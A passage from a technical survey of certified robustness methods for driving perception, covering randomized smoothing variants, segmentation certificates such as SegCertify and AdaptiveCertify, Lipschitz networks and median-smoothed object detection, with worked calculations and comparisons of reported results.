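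Reinterpreting the certificate as a claim about the calculated probabilities would not justify the radius either. The formula requires a probability obtained by averaging one fixed function over Gaussian noise. Here the slopes, and therefore the Dirichlet distribution, change whenever the input moves, so nothing limits how fast the calculated probability can fall. The method may be useful for choosing which images to certify fully, but its radii should not be used as guarantees in a safety argument.

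### Predicting the radius with a second network

A developer can also do the sampling in advance and train a network to predict its result. Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, runs 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the base model and records the share of votes for each label. A copy of the base model, with only its last layer retrained in the main experiments, then learns to predict these shares from the clean image. On the road, one run of this predictor gives a label and an estimate q of that label's probability under noise.

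The estimate q may be too high, so the developer calibrates it on images kept out of training. For each image, the developer uses sampling to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true probability of the predicted label, and records how far q exceeds this bound. With 1,000 calibration images and overestimates allowed on up to 24.9% of images, the correction δ is the 752nd smallest excess. The radius for a new image is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). For example, if q = 0.93, δ = 0.04 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.89) ≈ 0.61.

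This is conformal calibration, which uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. It assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's excess is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration images' excesses, so it exceeds δ at most 24.9% of the time. Adding 0.1% for errors in the calibration sampling gives a total failure level of 25%.

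That is the level in the main experiments, for RRISE and ordinary smoothing alike. With 10,000 copies for the latter, the share of images that were correct and had a positive radius was:

| Images | Ordinary smoothing | RRISE |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% |

The largest of these images are 64 by 64 pixels. An earlier predictor of this kind, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, reached only 17.76% on CIFAR-100 with the same calibration. Park and colleagues attribute this to its training loss, in which random errors in the vote shares do not average out.

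After about 50,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet, the preparation has saved as many runs of the network as it required. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 images is less than an hour of driving, so the runs used in preparation would hardly matter to a fleet.

The accuracies are nearly equal, but 25% means something different for each method. For ordinary smoothing, it is the chance that fresh noise causes the procedure to err on a given image, and lowering it reduces the radius only slightly. If 9,500 of 10,000 noisy copies agree at σ = 0.5, going from 25% to 0.1% lowers the radius from 0.81 to 0.79. For RRISE, it is mostly the share of images on which the predictor errs, and the predictor makes the same mistake each time it is run on one of them. To lower that share to 1%, δ has to be nearly as large as the largest errors in the calibration set, which reduces the radius for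 every image.

Like α, the 25% is measured against all inputs, not just the certified ones. If a system certified 40% of its inputs and 25% of all inputs received false certificates, more than half of its certificates would be false.

A more serious limitation for driving is that the guarantee assumes an unattacked input. An image altered to mislead the predictor is not exchangeable with the calibration images, so its predicted radius has no guarantee. The predictor is an ordinary network, and a small perturbation can change its label even when it would not change the smoothed model's. Ordinary smoothing samples around the image it receives, so its certificate is valid around that image even if it has been altered.

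### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a test that does account for attacks. For a fixed radius r, it replaces the compute-intensive certificate with a proxy that adds noise to the image once, runs the network and approves the image if the score for the predicted label is above a threshold. The guarantee limits false approvals, in which the proxy approves an image even though a perturbation has changed its label. In the experiments, false approvals may make up at most 5% of all inputs on average.

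To set the threshold, the developer runs the full smoothing certificate once on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. The proxy must rarely approve an image that the full certificate does not, so the developer picks the lowest threshold that keeps such approvals under a limit.

The limit comes from the earlier upper bound for a runner-up label. Applied to the proxy's answer, this bound means a perturbation of norm r can raise the probability of approval from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). For the rate to stay within 5% under attack, it must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) on clean images. With σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.41% at r = 0.5. With 500 calibration images, the 0.41% limit allows only one unwanted approval. At r = 0.75 the limit is 0.08%, and 500 images are too few to demonstrate such a low rate even with no unwanted approvals, so the proxy has to reject everything.

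The ImageNet results show the same decline. The table gives the share of images that each method approved with a ResNet-50 network, whether or not the label was correct.

| Radius | Full certificate, 2,000 runs | Proxy, 51 runs | Measured false-approval risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | none |

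The paper's reported speedup of 1,950 covers only the certification step. The system still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies to choose the label, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of 39. At the 2019 speed of 1.1 milliseconds per run, 51 runs take 56 milliseconds per frame, which is close to the time available between camera frames.

Ordinary smoothing with a small sample comes close to this result. With 50 copies for the label and 50 more for the certificate, it certifies a radius of 0.14 at α = 0.001 if at least 42 of the second 50 agree with the label. The full certificate's results at larger radii suggest that roughly 55% of images would pass, about as many as the proxy approves. This takes twice as many runs as the proxy but gives a guarantee for each image. LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network, is another option at this radius, with a certified accuracy of 41.2% from one run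 and no sampling error, compared with 48.53% for the proxy.

Taking more samples during calibration helps at larger radii. One variant draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image to estimate how often the image would pass the proxy test. For a vision transformer behind a denoiser, this raised the share of images that passed at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%, and made it possible for 38.9% to pass at radius 0.75. With the full certificate, 68.4% passed at radius 0.5 and 59.8% at 0.75.

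The system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. With this fallback, the system approved 72.35% of images at radius 0.14, using 829 runs on average. This is more than the full certificate approves alone, because the proxy's false approvals remain. The guarantee therefore still holds only on average, even though many of the approvals come from the full certificate.

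### When an average guarantee fails on a rare scene

RRISE and the proxy give marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs but not necessarily for any particular kind of input. Suppose a car records 10,000 independent scenes, 9,800 of them ordinary and 200 showing roadworks at night. The proxy falsely approves 1% of the ordinary scenes and 60% of the roadworks scenes.

| Scene | Number | False approvals | Rate |
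|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 98 | 1% |
| Roadworks at night | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 218 | 2.2% |

The overall rate is well within 5%, so the guarantee holds even though most of the roadworks scenes have a false approval. It would still hold if the proxy failed on all 200. Any kind of scene rarer than the allowed failure rate can go entirely unprotected, and an attacker may be able to choose such scenes. Ordinary smoothing with α = 0.001 limits the chance of a false certificate for each image separately, so it would produce at most 0.2 false certificates on average among the 200.

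The developer could calibrate the proxy separately for roadworks at night. At r = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, this takes at least 244 such scenes. The scenes have to be representative, so they should come from many separate drives. The car must also reliably recognise which threshold to use.

Because the risk is averaged over calibration sets, one unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too low. In one experiment with the vision transformer, the measured risk was 5.79% instead of 5%. Larger calibration sets reduce such deviations, but they do not help if road conditions change, for example when a fleet calibrated in summer drives in snow.

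| Method | Network runs per input | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, 2019 | 100,100 | Each input, 99.9% confidence | Independent Gaussian noise |
| Smaller fixed sample | 100 to 1,000, plus the label vote | Each input, same confidence, smaller radius | As above, with the sample size fixed in advance |
| Sequential bound | Varies; about 120 in the example, plus the label vote | Each input, same confidence | As above, with a bound valid at every stopping point |
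| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 1, plus slope calculations | None proven for the smoothed model | Network nearly linear across the noise; Dirichlet distribution fits |
| RRISE | 1 | Marginal; 25% failure level in the main tests | Input unattacked and exchangeable with the calibration images |
| Proxy alone | 51 | Marginal; at most 5% false approvals at a fixed radius | Original, unattacked scene exchangeable with the calibration images |
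| Proxy with fallback | 829 on average at radius 0.14 | Marginal, as for the proxy alone | As for the proxy alone |

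## Certifying every pixel of a street scene

A segmentation network assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image, so a certificate for one image must cover hundreds of thousands of predictions at once. The radius formula still works for each prediction, because a network that takes the whole image and outputs one pixel's class is an ordinary classifier, but combining the predictions into one certificate is difficult.

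### Why certifying pixels one by one fails

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers two direct ways to apply smoothing to segmentation. One treats the whole map of classes as a single label, so two maps that differ in one pixel count as different answers. A 1,024 by 512 image has 524,288 pixels. Even if the base model gave each pixel its usual class on 99.999% of noisy copies, with independent errors, it would produce the usual map on only about 0.5% of the copies, and no map would come near a majority.

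The other way is to run CERTIFY on every pixel. This needs no extra sampling, because each run of the network gives a vote for every pixel. A guarantee that the whole map stays the same holds only within the smallest radius certified for any pixel. Pixels on the edge between a car and the road often switch class under noise, and if CERTIFY abstains on one of them, the map as a whole has no certificate.

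The errors also add up across pixels, as they do over the frames of a drive. With α = 0.001 for each pixel, half a million tests can produce 524 false certificates on average, so each pixel needs a much stricter test, which takes more noisy copies to pass.

### SegCertify

SegCertify, a method by Fischer and colleagues, abstains on unstable pixels and certifies the others at one common radius. The developer first chooses a threshold τ between one half and 1.

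1. Draw n₀ noisy copies, usually 10, and note the most frequent class at each pixel.
2. Draw n new copies and count how often each pixel gets its class from step 1.
3. Calculate a p-value for each pixel. This is the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if the class had a true probability of exactly τ.
4. Use a multiple-testing correction to decide which p-values are small enough.
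5. Return the class at those pixels, with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(τ), and abstain on the rest.

The radius depends only on σ and τ, so the developer knows it before sampling starts. With τ = 0.75, it is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and 0.34 for σ = 0.5. A perturbation of norm 0.34, spread evenly over a full Cityscapes image, changes each value by about a thirtieth of a brightness step. Many pixels are robust beyond the certified radius. A pixel whose class has a probability of 0.99 has a true radius of 2.33σ, but SegCertify certifies only 0.67σ at τ = 0.75.

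Fischer and colleagues' theorem states that the output at a certified pixel stays the same throughout the ball, but their proof shows only that the pixel's class remains the most probable one. At the edge of the ball, the probability of that class can fall from just above τ to just above one half, so it no longer passes the threshold. An attacker can therefore make SegCertify abstain on a certified pixel. Apart from sampling errors, the attacker cannot make it return a different class, because no other class can exceed τ while this one has more than half the probability.

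### How many copies must agree

The simplest multiple-testing correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests, as described earlier for the frames of a drive. It works even though all the pixels share the same noisy copies, because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, regardless of how the errors depend on each other.

Take the image of 1,024 by 512 pixels again, with n = 100, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. The limit for each p-value is 0.001/524,288 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. If a class had a true probability of 0.75, the chances of high counts would be:

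| Copies that agree | p-value | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| 96 or more | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | No |
| 97 or more | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | No |
| 98 or more | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |

So 98 of the 100 copies must agree. A pixel tested on its own would need only 89. A full Cityscapes image has four times as many pixels, about 2.1 million, but still requires 98.

The correction makes SegCertify abstain on many pixels whose top class has a probability well above the threshold. A class with a true probability of 0.95 gets at least 98 votes only 12% of the time, compared with 92% for a class at 0.99. With 1,000 copies, only about 83% have to agree, so a class at 0.95 almost always passes.

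A higher threshold gives a larger radius but requires more copies to certify anything. At τ = 0.95, even 100 unanimous copies have a p-value of 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, which is too high even for one pixel. With half a million pixels, 0.95ⁿ must be at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ to certify any of them, which takes 392 unanimous copies. A full Cityscapes image takes 419. Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies at this threshold, which allows one dissenting vote per pixel.

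The same calculation gives the sampling ceiling for a whole image. With 100 copies, the largest radius that can be certified for a full Cityscapes image is 0.87σ, compared with 1.50σ for a single label. With 300 copies, no pixel can be certified at a threshold above about 0.93. This matches the measurements by Fischer and colleagues, where certified accuracy declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then dropped suddenly.

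### Holm's correction and error budgets

Fischer and colleagues recommend Holm's correction, which gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never certifies fewer pixels. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/N, where N is the number of pixels, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. In the worked example, 97 agreeing copies are enough for a pixel to pass once about 10% of the pixels have passed, and 96 are enough once about 89% have.

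On Cityscapes, switching from Bonferroni to Holm typically raised certified accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and by 1.25 points at most. The gain is usually small because most pixels are either very stable or clearly unstable. The sorting Holm requires takes about 0.1 seconds per image, so there is little reason not to use Holm.

Developers can also allow a fixed number of errors. If up to 524 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, may have a false certificate, the limit for each p-value becomes 525 times as large and 94 agreeing copies are enough. The procedure then has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding 524 errors. In simulations with a million components, Fischer and colleagues found that allowing even one error greatly increases the share certified. Allowing errors is risky for driving because they may not be spread evenly over the image, and a distant pedestrian can easily cover fewer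 than 524 pixels.

### Results on Cityscapes

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes images with HRNet, a convolutional segmentation network they had trained with noise of σ = 0.25. Training with noise lowered its accuracy on clean images from 97% to 91%. In some runs they halved the height and width of each noisy image before passing it to the network, then enlarged the output. They added the noise at full size and treated the resizing as part of the base model, so all the radii refer to the full-size image.

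| Network input | σ | τ | Copies | Radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Abstained | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 93 s |
| Full size | 0.25 | 0.90 | 300 | 0.32 | 86% | 14% | 205 s |
| Full size | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 92 s |
| Half size | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 76 s |
| Half size | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% | 76 s |
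| Half size | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 82% | 16% | 229 s |

Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that receive the correct class with a certificate. At a radius of 0.17, it is only one to three percentage points below the noise-trained network's ordinary accuracy. Many abstentions fall on pixels the network would have misclassified anyway, or on parts of the image the benchmark ignores, such as the bonnet of the camera car.

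None of these settings is fast enough for driving. With 100 copies, calculating the p-values alone took about 30 seconds per image, though Fischer and colleagues had not optimised their code.

### Certifying a broader class instead of abstaining

SegCertify abstains on a pixel that the base model labels "car" on half the noisy copies and "truck" on the other half, although both are vehicles. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* introduces AdaptiveCertify, which can certify such a pixel as "vehicle". It uses a tree of classes with the 19 Cityscapes classes at the bottom. For example, "bus" belongs to "vehicle", which belongs to "dynamic obstacle".

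For each pixel, AdaptiveCertify averages the network's class scores over the first ten noisy copies and calculates the gap between the two highest. A small gap suggests that the class is unstable, so on Cityscapes the procedure keeps the original class only if the gap is above 0.25 and otherwise moves up the tree to a broader one. It then draws new copies, converts each predicted class to the chosen level, and tests the counts as SegCertify does, with the Bonferroni correction. The test remains valid because AdaptiveCertify chooses the level from a separate sample, as CERTIFY does with its label.

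An attack can change the level, because the procedure chooses it from noisy copies of the image it receives. For a pixel certified as "vehicle", the procedure might return "car" or "dynamic obstacle", or abstain, but apart from sampling errors it cannot return "road". This is because the car and truck votes together keep more than half the probability throughout the ball, and AdaptiveCertify only returns a class whose probability exceeds a threshold of at least one half. A planner can rely on the certificate if it treats every class inside "vehicle" in a compatible way.

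Broader classes make it easy to inflate ordinary certified accuracy, since a procedure that labelled everything "obstacle or not" would rarely have to abstain. AdaptiveCertify's evaluation therefore uses a score called Certified Information Gain. A pixel scores 0 if the procedure abstains or returns a wrong class. If the certified class is correct and covers G of the 19 original classes, the pixel scores

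(log 19 − log G) / log 19,

and the image's score is the average over all its pixels. An original class scores 1, a class that covers two of them scores 0.76, and one that covers six scores 0.39. For SegCertify, which uses only the original classes, the score equals certified pixel accuracy.

The next table compares the two methods on 200 images from Cityscapes and 200 from ACDC, a collection of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Fischer and colleagues trained the network on Cityscapes, so its training data included no bad weather.

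| Images | Radius | SegCertify: score | SegCertify: abstained | AdaptiveCertify: score | AdaptiveCertify: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.17 | 0.89 | 7% | 0.90 | 5% |
| Cityscapes | 0.34 | 0.41 | 26% | 0.44 | 15% |
| Cityscapes | 0.41 | 0.86 | 12% | 0.87 | 9% |
| ACDC | 0.17 | 0.67 | 21% | 0.68 | 16% |
| ACDC | 0.34 | 0.25 | 26% | 0.27 | 18% |
| ACDC | 0.41 | 0.63 | 29% | 0.64 | 25% |

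AdaptiveCertify always abstains less than SegCertify, but its score is only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. At radius 0.34 on Cityscapes, abstentions fall by 11 percentage points and the score rises from 0.41 to 0.44. The gain is small partly because a broader class earns only part of a point, and some of the newly certified pixels may have the wrong class. SegCertify itself certifies a wrong class for roughly a third of the pixels at this setting, since it certifies 41% correctly and abstains on 26%.

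The comparison also slightly favours AdaptiveCertify, because its developers chose the gap thresholds on the first 100 test images of each dataset and then reported results on the first 200, which include those 100.

AdaptiveCertify helps most at the edges of objects. On Cityscapes at radius 0.17, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of pixels near an edge and 5.1% of the others, while AdaptiveCertify abstained on 13.7% and 3.7%. How useful the broader class is depends on the tree. The network sometimes switches between "building" and "person", which the tree can merge only into "obstacle". With that label, a planner can avoid driving there but can't determine whether the obstacle might step into the road.

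### Why two papers report 86% and 41% at the same radius

Fischer and colleagues report a certified pixel accuracy of 86% for SegCertify on Cityscapes at radius 0.34, while the comparison in the AdaptiveCertify paper gives 41% for the same method. Both papers used the same network weights, trained with σ = 0.25, so different training noise doesn't explain the gap. Both also certified with σ = 0.5, τ = 0.75 and 100 copies.

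The main difference is the size of the images given to the network. The 86% comes from half-size images, whereas the AdaptiveCertify experiments used full-size ones. Fischer and colleagues' own result at full size is only 34%.

The noise level used in training helps explain why image size matters so much. Halving an image's height and width roughly halves the noise, so when σ is 0.5, a network given the resized image receives noise of about 0.25, the level it was trained on. At full size the noise is 0.5, twice the training level, and the network fails on most of the image. Fischer and colleagues also describe the resizing as a natural form of denoising.

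At full size, the two figures still differ (34% and 41%), and neither paper explains why. The papers used different test images, which may account for some of the difference.

The 41% therefore results from one poor setting, not a limit of smoothing at this radius. AdaptiveCertify reports a score of 0.86 at the larger radius of 0.41, with the same network at full size. That experiment kept σ at the training level of 0.25 and obtained the larger radius by using τ = 0.95 and 500 copies. AdaptiveCertify's largest reported gains on Cityscapes also come from the poor setting. With a well-matched noise level, it reduces abstentions by two or three percentage points.

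### Placing a denoiser before the segmentation network

*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) takes the one-step diffusion denoising that Carlini and colleagues had used for classification and applies it to segmentation. A diffusion model with 552 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, cleans each noisy copy of the image. A segmentation network then labels the cleaned copy, and SegCertify counts the votes. For the main Cityscapes results, the segmentation network was a vision transformer with 571 million parameters, trained on images without added noise.

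With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, this combination had a certified pixel accuracy on Cityscapes of 77% at radius 0.17, 65% at 0.34 and 47% at 0.67. Laousy and colleagues report a large improvement over SegCertify, which reached 88%, 34% and 6% in their comparison. But those SegCertify figures are for full-size images and a network trained only at σ = 0.25. Denoising does worse than SegCertify's half-size results at every radius, including 0.34, where it certifies 65% of pixels compared with 86%. SegCertify also reaches 82% at radius 0.82, far above the denoiser's 47% at the smaller radius of 0.67.

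The denoiser accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels, so the system shrinks each street scene to that size and enlarges it afterwards, which loses a great deal of detail. This probably explains much of the gap. An HRNet trained only on clean images reached 58% certified accuracy at radius 0.17 when it received the image enlarged to full size, and 78% when it received a quarter-size image, which is close to the denoiser's resolution. At quarter size, this HRNet was slightly ahead of the full-size transformer at radius 0.17 and at 0.34, where it reached 68%.

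Denoising is most useful for a network that the developer cannot retrain. Without the denoiser, the same HRNet, trained on clean images, had a certified accuracy of only 18% at full size and 34% at quarter size. As in classification, one denoising step works better than many. On Cityscapes at radius 0.17, running the full chain of steps lowered the transformer's accuracy from 77% to 70%. In one example from another dataset, the full chain erased a person who was reading.

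### Counting the pixels that hold together

The methods so far check each pixel separately for a perturbation that could change its class. But an attacker has to use the same perturbation for all the pixels, and one that changes the left side of a scene may have little effect on the predictions on the right. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses this to certify a minimum number of pixels that keep their class under any single perturbation.

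Ordinary smoothing certificates cannot show this effect. They are balls around the same image, so a perturbation of norm ε leaves every ball with a smaller radius at once, whatever its direction. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore divide the image into a grid and use different noise for each cell's predictions, with little noise in and near the cell and more noise far away. If input value d has noise σ_d and changes by δ_d, a class with probability p keeps its lead as long as

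δ₁²/σ₁² + δ₂²/σ₂² + … < (Φ⁻¹(p))².

This is the usual two-way formula with each input value measured in units of its own noise. Changes in distant cells count for less because the noise there is larger.

Suppose the left and right halves of an image have 100 pixels each. The procedure labels each half using noise of 0.25 on that half and 1.0 on the other, and every pixel's class has a probability of 0.9. An attacker who puts the whole perturbation into one half needs a norm of 0.32 to break the certificates there. Breaking them in both halves takes a norm of 0.44, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between the halves. At a norm of 0.4, certifying each pixel separately guarantees none of the 200, while the collective certificate guarantees that at least 100 keep their class.

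For a real image, an optimisation program finds how to divide the perturbation so that it breaks the most certificates. To make this feasible, Schuchardt and colleagues group pixels with similar certificates and let the program count a pixel as partly broken. These simplifications can make the count of surviving pixels too low but never too high, so the guarantee remains valid.

The collective certificate guarantees how many pixels keep their predicted class under attack, but not which ones. A developer can restrict the count to one group, such as the pixels of a single pedestrian.

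The method works best when a network labels each pixel mainly from nearby parts of the image, because heavy noise elsewhere then does little harm. Schuchardt and colleagues report better accuracy and stronger certificates than earlier methods on such networks. However, each grid cell needs its own noisy copies of the image. Massena and colleagues cite 153,600 copies and 1,204 seconds (about 20 minutes) for one Cityscapes image.

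### Deterministic certificates from Lipschitz networks

The Lipschitz segmentation network that Massena and colleagues published in December 2025 also gives a joint guarantee, but without sampling. Its constraint limits how far the class scores of all pixels together can move when the input changes. Each pixel has a radius r, calculated from its two highest scores as in classification. To change several pixels at once, an attacker has to move all their scores, so a perturbation of norm ε can change m pixels only if

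r₁² + r₂² + … + r_m² ≤ ε².

To find the worst case, the procedure sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, until the sum reaches ε². If 1,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.01, a perturbation of norm 0.1 can change the labels of at most 100 of them, so 900 are guaranteed to keep theirs, while certifying each pixel separately would guarantee none.

Pixels that the network already misclassifies count as having a radius of zero. The procedure therefore gives a lower limit on accuracy under attack for test images. It can also calculate how large a perturbation would have to be to push accuracy below a given level. On the road, where the true classes are unknown, the same sum gives an upper limit on how many predictions can change.

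Massena and colleagues describe the method as about 600 times faster than smoothing. This figure comes from the earlier comparison with SegCertify, where smoothing was more accurate but took about a minute per image, even with only 60 to 120 noisy copies. SegCertify's result depends heavily on the number of copies. At radius 0.1, it was 53% with 60 copies and 83% with 80, using the best noise level for each.

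Massena and colleagues compared the two certificates on the same Lipschitz network, using photographs of pets at 128 by 128 pixels. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to beat the Lipschitz certificate and was about 2,000 times slower. Much of smoothing's lead on Cityscapes therefore seems to come from the more accurate base model it can use.

### Accuracy, radius and guarantee compared

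The next table shows one Cityscapes result for each method that has a comparable figure.

| Method | Radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, half size | 0.34 | 86% | No certified pixel changes to another class; 99.9% confidence for the whole image |
| SegCertify, half size | 0.82 | 82% | Same |
| AdaptiveCertify, full size | 0.41 | Score of 0.87 | Same, but some pixels have a broader class |
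| Denoiser and transformer | 0.34 | 65% | Same as SegCertify |
| Lipschitz network | 0.17 | 77% | Limits the number of wrong pixels in the whole image; no sampling error |

The experiments used different test images and sizes, so differences of a few points mean little, but the differences in radius are much larger. For offline certification, SegCertify with a well-matched noise level gives the largest radii at a useful accuracy. A vehicle that needs a certificate for the current frame can use only the Lipschitz network, which certifies a much smaller radius.

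High pixel accuracy can also hide poor results on pixels that show people, because roads and buildings fill most of a street scene. In the AdaptiveCertify experiments, SegCertify's score on Cityscapes at radius 0.17 falls from 0.89 to 0.65 when every class counts equally, and its abstention rate rises from 7% to 21%.

Massena and colleagues calculated a guarantee for the class "person" alone. They measured intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. An attacker can lower it by making the model miss pixels that show people or label other pixels as "person".

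| Perturbation norm | Lowest possible intersection over union for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.10 | 3.8% |

Against attacks with a norm of 0.1, the Lipschitz method guarantees that 81.8% of all pixels stay correct, but it guarantees almost nothing for pixels that show people. Real attacks may do less damage than these figures suggest, because the calculation allows every change in the scores within the Lipschitz limit, including some that no image could produce.

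## Certifying detected objects and predicted trajectories

Classification and segmentation networks assign classes from a fixed list, so their smoothed versions can take a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. An object detector also returns the coordinates of a box around each object, and a trajectory predictor returns the positions a road user will occupy over the next few seconds. Two noisy copies of an input almost never give the same coordinates, so no answer has a majority. A certificate for such a network therefore has to bound how far the output can move.

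A developer can fix a set of acceptable outputs, such as all paths within 2 metres of a given path, and calculate the perturbation radius within which the output stays in that set. Or the developer can fix the radius and calculate the range of outputs that perturbations within it could produce. The detection method below fixes the radius, and researchers have tried both approaches for trajectories.

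### Bounding a number with percentiles

Averaging over noisy copies of the input is the simplest way to smooth a numerical output, but it gives weak guarantees. The usual bound applies to functions with values between 0 and 1, so a developer has to rescale the output's full range. For example, a detector might place the left edge of a box at pixel 500 on average, in an image 1,000 pixels wide. For a perturbation 1.44 times the noise level, the bound guarantees only that the average stays between pixels 75 and 925. The bound uses only the average, so this range is just as wide even if every noisy copy puts the edge within a few pixels of 500.

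*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) uses the median instead, the value that half the noisy outputs fall below. Whether an output is at most some threshold t is a yes-or-no question, so the earlier result applies. A perturbation of norm r changes the probability of "yes", converted with Φ⁻¹, by at most r/σ. Suppose that a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy outputs on the original input are at most t. After the perturbation, the share is still at least Φ(r/σ − r/σ) = Φ(0) = 1/2, so the new median cannot be above t. By the same argument, the new median cannot be below the value of t for which the original share is Φ(−r/σ).

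The median under any perturbation of norm r therefore stays between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs:

| Perturbation | Lower percentile | Upper percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 40.1 | 59.9 |
| 0.5σ | 30.9 | 69.1 |
| 1σ | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| 2σ | 2.3 | 97.7 |
| 3σ | 0.1 | 99.9 |

If the left edges in the example follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, a perturbation of 1.44σ can move the median by at most 7.2 pixels. This bound now depends on how much the noisy outputs vary, not on the size of the image.

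The guarantee also applies when the vehicle receives an image altered by at most r. The original image is then within r of the altered one, so the median for the original must fall inside the range calculated from the altered image. A planner can treat this range as the places where the unattacked prediction could be.

The procedure estimates the percentiles from samples, so it has to widen the range a little. Chiang and colleagues draw 2,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25 and certify a radius of 0.36, which is 1.44σ. The percentiles for that radius are 7.5 and 92.5, or about the 150th and 1,850th of the sorted values. To be 99.999% confident in each limit, the procedure has to use roughly the 100th and 1,900th values. The sampling ceiling applies here too, because at radii beyond about 2.5σ even the largest of the 2,000 values might lie below the percentile needed, and the range then has no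 upper limit.

### Turning a list of boxes into fixed numbers

A detector returns a list of objects whose length and order can change from one noisy copy to the next. If it finds "car, dog, cyclist" in the first copy but misses the dog in the second, the second entry is a dog in one list and a cyclist in the other. Taking the median of the second entry across copies would combine values from two different objects.

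Chiang and colleagues first let the detector discard low-scoring boxes and those that largely overlap a higher-scoring one. They then divide the remaining boxes into bins by label and by position on a three-by-three grid, and sort the boxes in each bin by location. Failing to detect a dog therefore doesn't affect the entries for cars. If a noisy copy has fewer boxes than others, they fill the empty places with infinity. Each entry has four coordinates and a label, and they smooth all five separately.

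Filling empty entries with infinity makes the procedure strict. If more than about 5% of the noisy copies have no box at an entry, the upper limit is infinite and the object could disappear under attack. An extra box earlier in the bin can also shift every later box into the wrong entry.

Chiang and colleagues point out that the median, unlike an average, is always a value the base detector produced. This is true of each coordinate but not of the whole box. Suppose the detector places an object between pixels 10 and 50 in one noisy copy of the image, 20 and 90 in a second, and 60 and 70 in a third. The separate medians give a box from 20 to 70, which the detector did not predict for any copy. The limits remain valid because the proof treats each coordinate separately.

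### The certified detection score

The procedure finds the box within the four coordinate limits that has the lowest intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. It needs to check only 16 boxes because the worst case always has each coordinate at one of its limits. A detection is certifiably correct if the worst-case IoU is above 0.5 and the label cannot change.

Small objects are less likely to pass this test. If the predicted box is exactly right and each edge can move by 10 pixels, a box 100 pixels square can shrink to 80 pixels square, which gives an overlap of 0.64. A box 40 pixels square can shrink to 20 pixels square, which gives an overlap of 0.25 and fails the test. Distant pedestrians and cyclists are small in the image, so they need much tighter limits on edge movement than a nearby lorry does.

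Certified recall is the share of real objects with a certifiably correct detection. Certified precision is the number of those detections divided by the largest number of boxes the detector might return under attack. Chiang and colleagues calculate both at five score thresholds and combine them into certified average precision, a lower bound on the detector's average precision under any allowed perturbation.

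The method was tested on 5,000 everyday photographs from MS-COCO, using the YOLOv3 detector without retraining. On its own, YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.66%.

| Preparation | Smoothed, no attack | Certified at radius 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by score, no bins | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| Sorted by location, label bins | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Sorted by location, label and grid bins | 32.04% | 4.18% |
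| Same, without a denoiser | 9.49% | 0.44% |

Smoothing lowered the detector's ordinary score by a third, and very little of the remaining score was certified. Two detectors with higher ordinary scores did worse once smoothed, with certified scores of 1.67% for Mask R-CNN and 1.54% for Faster R-CNN. Chiang and colleagues say the certified scores are far below what real applications require. Each image also took 2,000 runs of the detector.

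An attack on the smoothed detector reduced recall by only 1.1%, which the researchers took as a sign that the certificate is loose. But the attack was fairly weak, because it used 20 steps and estimated each one from five noisy copies of the input. The true worst-case drop in recall could lie anywhere between 1.1% and the drop the certificate allows.

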